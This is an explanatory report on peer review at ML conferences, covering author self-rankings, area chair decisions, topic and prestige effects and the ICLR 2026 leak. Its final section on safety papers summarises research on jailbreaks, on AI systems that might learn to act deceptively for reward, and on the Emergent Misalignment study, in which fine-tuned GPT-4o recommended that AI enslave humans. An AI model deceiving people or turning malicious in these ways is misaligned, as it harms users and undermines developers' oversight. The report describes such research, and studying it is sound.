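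The Isotonic Mechanism also depends on authors judging their own work well, and a NeurIPS 2021 survey gives some reason to doubt that they do. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues report in *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* that the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, although the organisers had told them that the recent rate was about 21%. This overconfidence doesn't matter for the mechanism, which uses only the order of an author's papers, but disagreement about the order does. As mentioned earlier, co-authors disagreed about it a third of the time. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had also ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time.

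The ICML 2023 experiment tested whether such imperfect rankings are still useful. On 26 January 2023, just after the submission deadline, ICML asked its 18,535 authors to rank their papers and told them that their answers wouldn't affect any decisions. About 30% responded. Of those, 1,342 ranked several submissions, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 papers submitted. The longest ranking had 17 papers.

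| | Authors' highest-ranked papers | Authors' lowest-ranked papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before the rebuttal (1–10) | 4.80 | 4.50 |
| Accepted | 37.8% | 26.1% |
| Withdrawn or desk-rejected | 9.0% | 16.2% |

The difference in scores is small, but far too large to be due to chance. For 42% of authors, their lowest-ranked paper scored at least as high as their highest-ranked one. Authors had given this a 37% chance on average. Part of the gap in acceptance exists because authors were quicker to withdraw the papers they ranked lower. Excluding withdrawn and desk-rejected papers, ICML accepted about 42% of the highest-ranked papers and 31% of the lowest-ranked ones.

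Su and colleagues then tested whether adjusting the scores makes them more accurate. Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so they picked one of its review scores at random, adjusted it, and compared both the raw and adjusted versions with the average of the paper's other scores. Errors in that average add the same amount, on average, to the measured error of both versions, so the difference between the two measured errors is a fair estimate of how much the adjustment helped.

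Adjusted scores were closer to the other reviewers' opinion. The gain depended heavily on how many papers the author had ranked, as the later figures in the rejoinder show:

| Length of the author's ranking | Squared error of raw scores | After adjustment | After adjustment within topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 papers | 2.55 | 2.17 | 2.10 |
| 17 papers (two authors) | 2.16 | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The error fell by 15% for authors with two papers and by more than half for the two authors with 17. Some discussants thought this was unfair to junior researchers and small institutions, so Su and colleagues split each long list into blocks of papers on similar topics and adjusted each block separately, as in the last column. This made the gains more even and still cut the squared error by about 21% overall.

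These figures probably overstate what a conference would gain. The test adjusts a single review, while a conference would adjust the average of three or four, which has less error to remove. The authors who answered were volunteers with no reason to lie, and only 59% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if ICML used it in decisions. The test also counts a score as accurate if it matches what other reviewers think, so it can't show whether authors see merits that reviewers miss.

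A follow-up study used citations to look for such merits. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that over 16 months, the papers that authors had ranked highest received twice as many citations on average as those they had ranked lowest. This held for both accepted and rejected papers, and the rankings predicted citations better than review scores did. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their author's first choice. By chance, an author with two papers would rank either one first half the time, so 17 of 22 is strong but not overwhelming evidence. Authors may also give more talks about the papers they like best, which would bring in citations whether or not those papers are better.

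### How ICML used the rankings in 2026

After three years of pilot studies, ICML made cautious use of the mechanism in its 2026 round. Weijie Su was the conference's integrity chair, and Buxin Su, first author of the 2023 study, was the associate integrity chair. ICML asked authors with several papers to rank them just after the submission deadline. After receiving the first-round scores, the organisers calculated the adjusted scores and measured how far each was from the original.

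Area chairs saw only which of a few categories a paper fell into, based on the size of the difference between its adjusted score and the reviewers' score. They didn't see the adjusted score itself, or whether the authors thought more or less of the paper than the reviewers did. If the difference was large, the area chair could recruit an extra reviewer or reread the reviews more carefully. Authors could choose whether to take part.

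Hiding whether a score was adjusted up or down gives authors less to gain from a false ranking. In the example above, where the author ranked A over B and the scores were 4 and 6, each score differs from its adjusted score by one point, so both papers get the same flag. An author who ranks a weak paper first to get it accepted only draws attention to both papers. Authors who don't want to risk a second look at a luckily high score can skip the survey or rank all their papers as equal.

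ICML averaged co-authors' rankings because that had reduced the error most in the pilots. Su and Su's announcement says the mechanism rewards honest ranking, but averaging is the method that doesn't guarantee this in general when a paper has several authors. The flags lower the stakes enough that this may not matter much, but it would matter a great deal if a conference used the adjusted scores to decide which papers to accept.

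Su and Su intend the policy to help some papers without hurting any. That is optimistic, because area chairs have limited time, and the time they spend on flagged papers leaves less for others. The mechanism also can't flag a paper if none of its authors has another submission. In 2023, 23% of papers were in this position, though only a quarter of authors had more than one submission.

*Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, proposes using authors' rankings of their own papers to choose best paper awards. The conditions for authors to rank honestly may be easier to meet for awards, since an author hoping for one cares mostly about their best paper's score and gains little from raising a weak paper's score.

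ICML hasn't yet shown whether the flags worked. In May 2026, Su and colleagues wrote that a randomised experiment was under way at the conference and that they expected to report the findings later that year. ICML's blog had posted no results by late November, although it had already published the next round's rules in Huang, Mairal and colleagues' *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*. Comparing flagged papers with similar unflagged ones would show whether the flags led area chairs to recruit more reviewers or change more decisions. To find out whether those decisions were better, ICML would also need new reviews of the same papers by people who had seen neither the flags nor the first reviews.

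## How do area chairs turn scores into decisions?

An area chair has to turn a paper's scores into a recommendation, which is easy for most papers. Arbuzov and colleagues measured how well the mean score predicts the decision at ICLR, leaving out withdrawn papers. They used the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher mean score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

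| | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from first-round scores | 0.915 | 0.877 | 0.870 |
| Prediction from final scores | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.944 |
| Share of first-round leaders that ICLR accepted | 79% | 75% | 75% |

(The first-round leaders are the papers with the highest first-round means, as many as ICLR accepted that year.)

The 2025 figure of 0.944 probably overstates how much scores drive decisions, because some reviewers may change their score to match the decision they expect. First-round scores avoid that problem but don't reflect what reviewers learned later.

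Very high or very low scores largely determine the decision. ICLR 2025 accepted 93% of papers in the top tenth by mean first-round score and about 1% of those in the bottom fifth. In the four tenths just below the top one, the acceptance rate fell from 77% to 58%, 37% and 26%.

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, identified the difficult cases at ICLR from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they found the mean score at which a paper had even odds of acceptance, then included all papers within half a standard deviation of it. This band held 10,416 of the 27,142 papers with a decision, or 38%. Acceptance rose from about 12% at its lower edge to 86% at its upper edge, so scores still matter a lot within the band, but area chairs have a real choice.

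If an area chair ranks papers only by mean score, many decisions depend on luck. Kitch and Shah calculated that if ICLR 2026 had decided this way, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one level would have reversed the decision on about 30% of papers.

### How area chairs differ

For *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 experienced ICLR area chairs in August and September 2023. Fourteen of them used their own judgment and seniority, and tended to read the papers and argue for ideas they found promising. Others thought reading the papers was the reviewers' job, so they listened to all sides and went with the consensus or the most convincing argument. Some spent about ten minutes on a paper, and others spent 45 minutes to several hours.

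The chairs also differed in how they weighed conflicting reviews. Eighteen relied on long, detailed reviews that gave evidence and came from reviewers who took part in the discussion. Five relied on the reviewers whose expertise best matched the paper, and three used the authors' replies to judge how good each review was. Two chairs could therefore read the same four reviews and reach opposite decisions without either being careless. Length and detail have become worse signs of effort since 2023, because a language model can produce both in seconds.

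Sixteen chairs tried to bring reviewers to a consensus, for example by urging those with extreme or weakly argued views to read the other reviews. These efforts may explain some of the convergence in scores during the discussion. Five worried about whether they had the right to overrule reviewers. One of them told the interviewers, "There are times when I think all the reviewers are wrong," and wondered whether it was still their job to overrule the reviewers.

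The interviews can't show how common each style is. Arous and colleagues emailed 540 former chairs, and those who agreed to be interviewed are probably more conscientious than most. Conferences have also since grown several times over and recruited many new chairs.

The rules encourage area chairs to agree with the reviewers, since those who do have much less to explain. In its 2026 guide, ICLR told senior area chairs, who each oversaw about 15 area chairs, to discourage chairs from overriding reviewers without discussing it with them first. The senior chairs also had to compare all the meta-reviews to keep standards consistent, and be ready to discuss with the program chairs any recommendation that went against the reviewers.

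At NeurIPS 2025, which had 13 submissions for every area chair, the program chairs looked for agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair when reviewers were split. NeurIPS reports that the program chairs often accepted papers that area chairs had argued for over the reviewers' objections. They also rejected some highly rated papers in which an area chair had found a serious problem after the rebuttal. Authors couldn't reply to these late objections, because giving everyone a fair chance to reply would have added weeks to the schedule. The program chairs checked by hand many of the decisions that didn't fit the scores, but didn't have time to check them all.

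### Did chairs follow the scores more closely in 2025?

Yang and colleagues think so. They grouped each year's ICLR papers by mean score and calculated the entropy of the outcomes in each group, a measure of how unpredictable they are:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of the group's papers with a given outcome, and the sum runs over the four possible outcomes (rejection, poster, spotlight and oral). If every paper in a group has the same outcome, *H* is 0. With natural logarithms, *H* is 0.69 if half are rejected and half become posters. Average *H* across all groups generally rose as ICLR grew, but in 2025 it dropped well below that trend. Yang and colleagues conclude that area chairs under pressure relied more on the average score.

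The figures from Arbuzov and colleagues support this only weakly, since final scores separated accepted from rejected papers about as well in 2024 (0.941) as in 2025 (0.944). Some of the drop in entropy may come from how chairs chose spotlights and orals, which the separation measure doesn't cover. Reviewers also changed more scores in 2025. If some did so to match the outcome they expected, scores would predict decisions better without any change in how area chairs worked.

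### When reviewers disagree

Papers with the same mean score can have very different individual scores. For ICLR 2025, Yang and colleagues compared combinations of scores that occurred at least 30 times. Just below the acceptance line, papers with a wide gap between their highest and lowest scores got in more often than papers with a narrow gap, but just above the line they got in less often.

Their tentative explanation is that one strong supporter can get a paper accepted when its average score is slightly too low, while continued disagreement over a paper slightly above the cutoff suggests that a reviewer has found a problem the authors couldn't fix. The interviews make this plausible, since a chair who likes to champion promising papers will find it easier with an enthusiastic reviewer's support.

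A duller explanation also fits. Suppose the line is near 5.5 and chairs count votes to accept (scores of 6 or more) as well as looking at the mean:

| Scores | Mean | Highest minus lowest | Votes to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 6, 6, 6 | 5.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5.75 | 1 | 3 |
| 5, 5, 5, 8 | 5.75 | 3 | 1 |

Chairs who followed the majority would accept the paper with the wider gap at 5.25 and the one with the narrower gap at 5.75, which matches the data. Papers with scores such as 3, 5, 5, 8 could be used to distinguish the explanations. Such a paper has the same mean (5.25) and the same single vote to accept as one with 5, 5, 5, 6, but its supporter is more enthusiastic. If ICLR accepts papers with 3, 5, 5, 8 more often, chairs consider enthusiasm as well as the number of votes to accept.

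In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern at ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Disagreement among reviewers modestly helped papers with a mean score below 5. Rejected papers had more varied scores than accepted ones both above 6 and between 5 and 6. The result between 5 and 6 can't confirm or refute the switch that Yang and colleagues saw, because that range includes papers on both sides of the acceptance line, which moved over the years.

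### The same score in different research areas

Acceptance rates also vary by subject. Xu and colleagues used software to sort 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into topics by their titles and abstracts. Among the 146 topics with enough papers, acceptance rates ran from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images.

Reviewers may simply have thought better of the papers on some topics. To check, Xu and colleagues predicted acceptance from the score and the year, then tested whether adding the topic improved the prediction:

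log-odds of acceptance = *α* + *β* × score + *γ* × year + topic effect

A paper's topic seems to matter for acceptance beyond its score, though the evidence is not overwhelming. The first test gave p = 0.005, or 0.018 after allowing for papers that belong to several topics. A stricter version counted each paper once and gave each year its own curve relating scores to acceptance. Its test statistic was 180, compared with about 146 expected if topic made no difference (p = 0.028).

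The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. This table compares the five topics with the highest acceptance rates at a given score with the five that had the lowest:

| Mean score, within 0.125 | All papers | Five highest topics | Five lowest topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 15.4% | 29.0% | 3.6% |
| 5.0 | 29.6% | 52.6% | 6.6% |
| 5.5 | 48.0% | 69.6% | 23.8% |
| 6.0 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 49.1% |

At 5.0 the ratio is eight to one. Xu and colleagues call this the largest gap they observed and warn that picking out the extremes inflates it. Pooling six years probably inflates it further, because the scale changed and the acceptance line fell in 2026. A paper scoring 5.0 was much more likely to be accepted that year than in 2021, and topics that boomed recently have a larger share of their papers in 2026.

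Comparing topics within 2026 avoids that problem. Among 47 topics, the median gap between two topics' acceptance rates for papers scoring about 5.0 was 6.2 percentage points. The topic at the 90th percentile had an acceptance rate 15.3 points higher than the topic at the 10th.

Even the 6-point figure includes a good deal of luck. Suppose two topics have 100 papers each at that score and every paper has a 50% chance of acceptance. The two acceptance rates will differ by more than 4.8 points half the time. With 50 papers each, the minimum that Xu and colleagues set for these comparisons, that figure rises to 6.7 points. The real difference between two typical topics is therefore probably smaller than 6 points.

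### Why would topic matter?

Xu and colleagues tested simple versions of four explanations:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some communities score more harshly | Putting each area's scores on a common scale removes the differences in acceptance | 79% of the spread remains |
| Expert reviewers are stricter | Topics that need higher scores have more confident reviewers | Correlation of −0.10 |
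| Fast growth brings in weak papers | Acceptance falls most in the areas that grow most | Correlation of −0.05 |
| Chairs weigh soundness against contribution differently | Topics that need more of one need less of the other | Harder topics need more of both |

These tests don't rule out much. The reported p-values for the two correlations (0.63 and 0.86) imply about 25 and 14 groups of papers, so only strong relationships would have shown up. Reviewers' stated confidence is also a poor measure of expertise. Xu and colleagues say that more complicated versions of all these explanations remain possible.

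They also added other information that chairs could see, including how much the reviewers disagreed, how confident they were, how long their reviews were, and how much reviewers and authors wrote in the discussion. The topic effect was as strong as before.

A topic's popularity may also affect decisions. Xu and colleagues compared ten fast-growing topics, such as language-model agents and test-time scaling, with ten whose growth had stalled, such as graph neural networks. In 2026 the groups had similar median scores (4.29 and 4.22), but ICLR accepted 32.5% of papers on the growing topics and 24.6% of papers on the stalled ones. Area chairs could be biased towards popular topics, or they could be favoring papers that will start good discussions at the conference, as some told Arous and colleagues they try to do. Topics can also lose their advantage. Graph learning went from 4.9 percentage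 points above the conference's average acceptance rate in 2024 to 5.9 below it in 2026.

None of this shows that chairs treated any topic unfairly. If chairs know that reviewers in their field are harsh, they are right to accept papers there at lower scores, a correction that reviewer-level calibration can't easily make. The same gap would appear if chairs were following a fad, and we can't tell from the public record which explanation is right. Xu and colleagues object that chairs don't record these adjustments, so nobody can check whether they are justified. They tried to repeat the analysis for NeurIPS 2024, but the public sample had 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones.

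Xu and colleagues propose that conferences publish acceptance rates by area and score after every round, broken down further by soundness and contribution. At ICLR, where the data are already public, this would take little more than a web page. Authors might then file borderline papers under whichever area looks easiest. Xu and colleagues reply that authors already consider this when choosing an area, and that published figures are better than rumours. Each rate should appear with the number of papers behind it, or readers will mistake chance variation in small areas for policy.

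### Do area chairs favor well-known institutions?

ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers and area chairs but lets authors post their papers online before the decision, so an area chair may have seen a paper on social media with the names attached. Ibrahim and colleagues used their borderline band to test whether this matters.

Among papers with the same scores, those with no author from a top-25 computer science institution were less likely to be accepted, by 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other. Reviewers' scores hardly differed between the two groups, so the gap arose at the decision. The gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors had posted a preprint and 0.2 points for the rest. This would fit with some chairs recognising the authors and letting that influence them. But authors who post early may differ in other ways, and nobody knows which chairs had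 seen which preprints.

The evidence for the overall gap is also weak. When Ibrahim and colleagues randomly shuffled the institution labels within each year, 67% of the shuffles for one half of the data and 20% for the other produced gaps at least as large. They found no stable disadvantage for teams that included women or for authors outside rich Western countries.

They then asked whether chairs had held the less prestigious papers to a higher standard. If so, those papers should have done better afterwards than other papers with the same scores and the same decision. Instead, papers from less prestigious institutions received fewer citations, whether they were accepted or rejected. This doesn't prove that the decisions were fair, because famous institutions attract citations whatever the quality of the work, and the correction for this is imperfect. The test also can't show whether chairs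 used prestige as an accurate guide to quality, which hiding the authors' names is meant to prevent.

### The ICLR 2026 leak

In November 2025 ICLR lost both its anonymity and its revised scores. ICLR has published a timeline of the first two days:

| US Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 November, 10:09 | ICLR learns of a flaw in OpenReview that exposes the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs |
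| 11:10 | OpenReview fixes the flaw |
| 12:09 | ICLR learns that a file with details of 10,000 submissions is circulating |
| 16:30 | ICLR stops reviewers from editing their reviews |
| 28 November, 05:30 | ICLR finds that someone has posted reviewers' names publicly under 600 papers |
| 21:30 | OpenReview finishes restoring the original reviews |
| 23:00 | ICLR finishes assigning every paper to a new area chair |

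The file covered 45% of the conference's papers. ICLR received reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. It had also heard that people might have known about the flaw since 11 November, the day the reviews came out. Any score change during the discussion could therefore have resulted from pressure.

The chairs considered starting again with new reviewers but decided it would create too much work and disrupt other conferences. Instead, they restored all review texts and scores to what they were at the start of the discussion. The new area chairs could still read what authors and reviewers had written to each other. The chairs put the area chairs in groups of three to discuss hard cases, offered to recruit emergency area chairs for any who had too many papers, and moved the deadline for meta-reviews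 from 20 December to 6 January. ICLR banned the person who had spread the names and rejected the papers of members who had tried to collude.

In 2026, ICLR told the new chairs to infer how each discussion would have ended, and found that acceptance followed reviewers' opinions much as in other years. The program chairs took this as a sign that the approach had worked. It is at most weak evidence that reviewers don't need to revise their scores as long as an area chair reads the discussion. The program chairs gave no figures and didn't say whether they compared the 2026 decisions with earlier years' first-round scores or final ones. A similar relationship between scores and acceptance also doesn't mean that the same papers got in, since two conferences could each accept half the papers with a given score and choose completely different halves. And the new chairs had extra time and colleagues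 to consult, which an ordinary round might not provide.

No independent analysis of the reset seems to exist, though the public data would allow one. In 2025, first-round scores separated accepted from rejected papers with a value of 0.870, and final scores with 0.944. If the new chairs recovered the information that discussion normally adds, the 2026 reset scores should predict decisions about as well as first-round scores usually do. A value nearer 0.94 would suggest that chairs simply followed the reset scores and that many good rebuttals did not affect decisions.

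The closest thing to outside evidence is the 2026 result from Ibrahim and colleagues. Using an analysis plan they had fixed before seeing that year's data, they found that borderline papers without an author from a top-25 institution were 2.8 points less likely to be accepted than others with the same scores. This time the gap passed the shuffling test (p = 0.033), and they consider it their strongest evidence that the gap is real. But 2026 was an unusual year. Authors' names had been circulating for nearly half the papers before the new chairs decided, and the reset scores left out whatever the discussion had added, so chairs had more to judge for themselves. Either could have widened the gap.

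### Did NeurIPS 2025 run out of room?

In 2025, social media posts accused NeurIPS of making senior area chairs reject papers already recommended for acceptance, because the venue was too small. One anonymous senior area chair said about 400 papers were rejected this way.

The program chairs wrote that space had played a "negligible role" in decisions compared with scientific merit. They accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in the main track, or 24.5%, which they described as comfortably below what the venue could hold and in line with earlier years. Accepting another 400 papers would have raised the rate to 26.4%.

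Both accounts could be partly true. The program chairs say they told senior area chairs about the space limit and watched it closely. Some senior area chairs may have become stricter as a result, which could have left the number of accepted papers below the limit. Senior area chairs also overturn recommendations every year to keep standards even, so the rejection of a paper with good scores and an area chair's support doesn't prove that space was short.

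Most reviews of rejected NeurIPS papers aren't public, so outsiders can't settle the question. The program chairs could answer most of it by publishing the venue's capacity and how many area chair recommendations they and the senior area chairs reversed.

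## How do safety and alignment papers fare in this process?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm through misuse, accidents or unwanted behaviour. Alignment research is the part that tries to make a system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Much of this work is experimental, including research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model when it answers) and preference training (in which a model learns from people's choices between possible answers). Conceptual work argues about how future systems might behave and may contain no experiments.

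Researchers disagree about what counts as safety or alignment research. In a blog post called *Emergent Misalignment*, Kwon describes doing alignment research on moral dilemmas, where no answer is clearly right, and calls work on models that turn malicious "a completely different beast". In *An Alignment Journal*, the founders of a new journal for the field call "AI Alignment" "a broad and often contested label". Any acceptance rate for safety papers therefore depends on which papers are counted as safety papers.

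### Where ICLR files safety papers

ICLR authors choose a primary area for each submission. In 2024 the closest area to safety and alignment was "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", which had 535 papers according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). In 2025 and 2026 the area was called "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". Interpretability has a separate area.

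The newer label still covers many papers that few people would call AI safety. One ICLR 2026 submission under it is about federated learning, a way for several organisations to train a model together without sharing their data. Some alignment papers are also filed under other labels. A 2026 spotlight paper on training models to satisfy conflicting preferences has "AI Safety" as a keyword but was filed under large language models. So an acceptance rate for the label would include many papers from outside the field and leave out many from within it.

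### How often does ICLR accept them?

| ICLR | Papers under the safety label | Accepted under the label | Accepted across the conference | Mean score across the conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 535 | 30% | 31% | 5.11 |
| 2025 | – | – | 32% | 5.12 |
| 2026 | – | – | 27% | 4.21 |

The conference-wide rates come from the fact sheets that ICLR issues each year, and the mean scores come from Paper Copilot. No published analysis seems to give a rate or a mean score for the combined safety label in 2025 or 2026, or separate rates for jailbreaks, interpretability or preference training. Anyone could calculate them from ICLR's public records, though they would first have to decide which papers belong to each of the narrower topics.

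The 30% comes from *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which counts withdrawn papers as rejected. Counted this way, the whole conference accepted 2,235 of 7,158 papers, or 31.2%. The difference between the label's rate and the conference's amounts to fewer than ten papers. The label covers 535 papers, so chance alone could move its rate by about four percentage points in either direction.

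Xu and colleagues report worse results for the same year. They say that three labels ICLR used only in 2024, including the societal label, show "the most extreme disadvantages" of any area. They give no figure for this and warn that it may partly reflect how loosely ICLR had defined the labels. Another of the three was "general machine learning", which ICLR explained as "none of the above". Papers that don't clearly fit an area collect under labels like these, and they may do badly for that reason alone.

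The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the safer conclusion is that ICLR 2024 accepted papers under this label about as often as others, because the 30% is the only actual number. Both accounts could be right if Xu and colleagues meant that these papers were accepted less often than others with the same scores, since the papers might have scored above average and still been accepted at an average rate. But their remark comes in a discussion of acceptance rates that don't account for score.

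Zhang and colleagues came to their figure while testing whether a language model could choose the programme. They had GPT-4o mini look at three million random pairs of ICLR 2024 submissions and pick the better paper in each. To turn these choices into a ranking, they gave every paper a strength *β* and assumed that paper *i* beats paper *j* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ))

The researchers ranked the papers by strength, using the values that made the model's choices most probable, and selected as many papers from the top as ICLR had accepted. This selection included 51% of the societal papers, whereas ICLR accepted 30%.

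This could mean that human reviewers undervalue such work, but the model's choices were odd in other areas too. It would have accepted 12% of the papers on learning theory, while the reviewers accepted 50%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it favors applied work or can't follow difficult mathematics. The papers it chose averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for those ICLR accepted. When the researchers made the model accept papers in each area at the reviewers' rates, the average for its choices fell to 19.0. The areas it favored were therefore not obviously weaker by citations, but the difference is small and the averages combine all areas.

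### Would reviewers disagree more about safety papers?

No published study isolates the effect of rebuttals or score scales on safety research. Paper Copilot's archive holds first-round and final scores for ICLR 2024 and 2025, so someone could check whether reviewers change their scores more or less often for safety papers than for other papers. Until then, the only option is to start from the results for ICLR as a whole and ask whether safety papers differ in ways that would change them.

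Arbuzov and colleagues measured how review noise varies with expertise by comparing reviewers who rated their own confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 with those who rated it lower. At ICLR 2025 the noise was 3.9 among the confident reviewers and 5.1 among the others, up from 2.7 and 4.0 in 2023. At the 2025 levels, four less confident reviewers are about as informative as three confident ones.

Safety papers plausibly get more reviewers who are unsure of their judgment, though nobody has measured this. The field is young and conferences draw reviewers largely from their own authors, so a paper on deceptive behaviour in language models may go to someone who works on language models but has never read about deception.

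Suppose it is true. The noise model gives a rough idea of what would happen to a field whose papers are as good as everyone else's but whose reviewers are all unsure:

| | Confident reviewers | Unsure reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate for the whole field | 32% | 33% |
| Chance for a paper better than 90% of the pool | 74% | 71% |
| Chance for a paper better than 30% of the pool | 12% | 15% |

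(This assumes four reviews per paper, scores that aren't rounded, and an acceptance line that lets in 32% of the papers with confident reviewers.)

Noisier reviews would hurt the best safety papers and help the weaker ones. The field's overall acceptance rate would rise, but only slightly. It would rise because most papers are below the acceptance line, so spreading out the scores pushes more papers over it than under it. If safety papers have a low acceptance rate, noise can't be the main reason.

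A consistent bias would do more damage. If one of four reviewers scored a paper two points lower than an equally good paper on a familiar topic, the first paper's mean score would be half a point lower. In Xu and colleagues' data for 2021 to 2026, ICLR accepted 48% of papers with a mean near 5.5 and 30% of those near 5.0.

Conceptual papers seem the most vulnerable in this process. In its 2026 instructions for the main track, ICML reserves an overall score of 5 or 6 for papers with good or strong evaluation and reproducibility, and gives "limited evaluation" as an example of the weaknesses that lead to a 4. A reviewer who applies these definitions literally will struggle to give more than a 4 to an argument about systems that don't exist yet. ICML also tells reviewers to accept theoretical analysis as support and not to insist on a new method, so a generous reviewer has some room to score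 higher.

Rebuttals may also help such papers less. An author can answer "you only tested one model" by testing another, but has no equally quick reply to "I don't believe future systems will behave like this". The reviewer might still change their mind, but that takes an argument about premises rather than new results.

Reviewers will raise ethical concerns about jailbreak papers, which explain how to break a model's safeguards, more often than about papers on faster training. They can flag a paper for its potential harmful uses, and ICML's definitions of the two lowest scores mention unaddressed ethical considerations. Authors can usually answer these concerns in a rebuttal, for instance by explaining that they warned the developers first, provided that the reviewer reads it.

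The best evidence that poorly matched reviewers can lower a type of paper's chances of acceptance comes from natural language processing. According to Xu and colleagues, ACL's program chairs had found that papers making less mainstream kinds of contribution were at a disadvantage. In 2023 the chairs matched reviewers to the type of contribution. The disadvantage disappeared, and less mainstream areas had a slight advantage. Other things may also have changed by then, and the papers weren't about safety, but poor matching could easily hurt safety papers in the same way.

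Who writes a paper may also matter. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author among the reviewers. ICLR reports that it rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. Many were of low quality, and the chairs mention AI-generated work. But safety researchers who work independently or at small non-university organisations are more likely than most to have no co-author who qualifies as a reviewer. ICLR 2027 allows each author only one submission without a reviewing author.

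ICLR's chairs also cite complaints from another conference about "slopterpretability", a nickname for AI-generated interpretability papers on pointless questions. Reviewers who have seen many of these may be more suspicious of legitimate interpretability papers.

### Does growth help?

Other evidence points towards an advantage. As described earlier, ICLR accepts papers on fast-growing topics more often than papers on topics that have stalled, and several of the growing topics overlap with safety. Xu and colleagues list ten of them, including these three:

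| Topic | Papers, 2025 → 2026 | Accepted 2025 | Accepted 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) | 39 → 108 | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| Using one language model to judge another's answers | 72 → 230 | 41.7% | 29.1% |
| Language-model agents | 107 → 318 | 29.9% | 26.1% |
| Average of the ten growing topics | – | 40.5% | 32.5% |
| All ICLR papers | – | 32.2% | 28.5% |

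In 2025 the first two topics did much better than the conference as a whole. By 2026 they were within a percentage point of it. The growing topics that still had a clear advantage were mostly technical, such as new kinds of generative model. Agent papers were below average in both years, although their number tripled.

The 41.0% rate for hallucinations is 16 papers out of 39, so a few different reviewers could have changed it considerably. The list also has a selection problem, because Xu and colleagues ranked topics by growth between 2025 and 2026, and authors choose topics partly by looking at what a conference has just accepted. A topic that happened to do well in 2025 would attract more papers in 2026 and qualify for the list. Its acceptance rate would then tend to fall back, as most of the rates on the list did.

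In 2025 the ten growing topics also had higher scores than the declining ones (a median of 5.46 compared with 4.97), so at least part of their advantage came from reviewers rather than area chairs. It is unknown whether jailbreaks and preference training followed the same pattern. Safety is popular, and popularity could offset some of the disadvantages above, but researchers have measured neither the effect of popularity nor those disadvantages for safety papers.

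### Three well-known papers

The best-received safety paper at ICLR 2025 was *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Qi, Panda and colleagues. It argues that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a model's answer, so an attacker who gets past those words gets past the training. Its four reviewers gave it 10, 8, 10 and 10, a mean of 9.5. Accepted papers that year averaged 6.43. If one of the 10s had been a 3, the mean would still have been 7.75. OpenReview doesn't keep old scores, so we can't tell from the public page whether any of them rose after the rebuttal.

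It also won one of that year's three Outstanding Paper awards. The award committee started with 36 papers that area chairs had recommended or that had exceptional scores, and every member read the finalists and ranked them on theoretical insight, practical impact, writing and rigour (ICLR, 2025). Papers get far less attention than this in an ordinary acceptance decision.

The second paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), is almost entirely conceptual. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that surpasses people at many critical tasks) could develop goals that conflict with human interests if developers trained it as they train today's models. The same argument appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title.

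In the forum version, Ngo and colleagues warn that without substantial preventive action, "AGIs will likely use their intelligence to pursue goals which are very undesirable". In the more cautious abstract in ICLR's proceedings, they write that such systems "could learn to act deceptively to receive higher reward". It is unclear from the records whether reviewers asked for the change. They call the work a position paper, and ICLR published it with its ordinary papers in 2024.

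ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the first preprint, on 30 August 2022, and the conference in May 2024. Mindermann uploaded a fifth version in the month of ICLR's submission deadline, a sixth after the decision, and two more in 2025, so revisions continued well after the paper was accepted.

In the third paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by recommending that AI enslave humans. When the training data gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class, the effect disappeared.

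Betley and colleagues presented the work behind *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* at an ICLR 2025 workshop. In July, ICML gave it a spotlight and a talk in a session on alignment and agents, and according to Kwon, *Nature* published it in January 2026. *Nature*'s public review file contains the referees' reports on each version in order, followed by the authors' rebuttals. Readers can therefore see what the referees thought before the authors replied, a record that OpenReview overwrites.

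Researchers continued checking after the conference. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on several harmless datasets. The model became misaligned according to the standard test, which the original paper also used. After reading the model's answers, the researchers concluded that the test overstates the effect, because it counts several kinds of answer that don't show a narrow lesson spreading to unrelated questions. They still consider their own main result valid.

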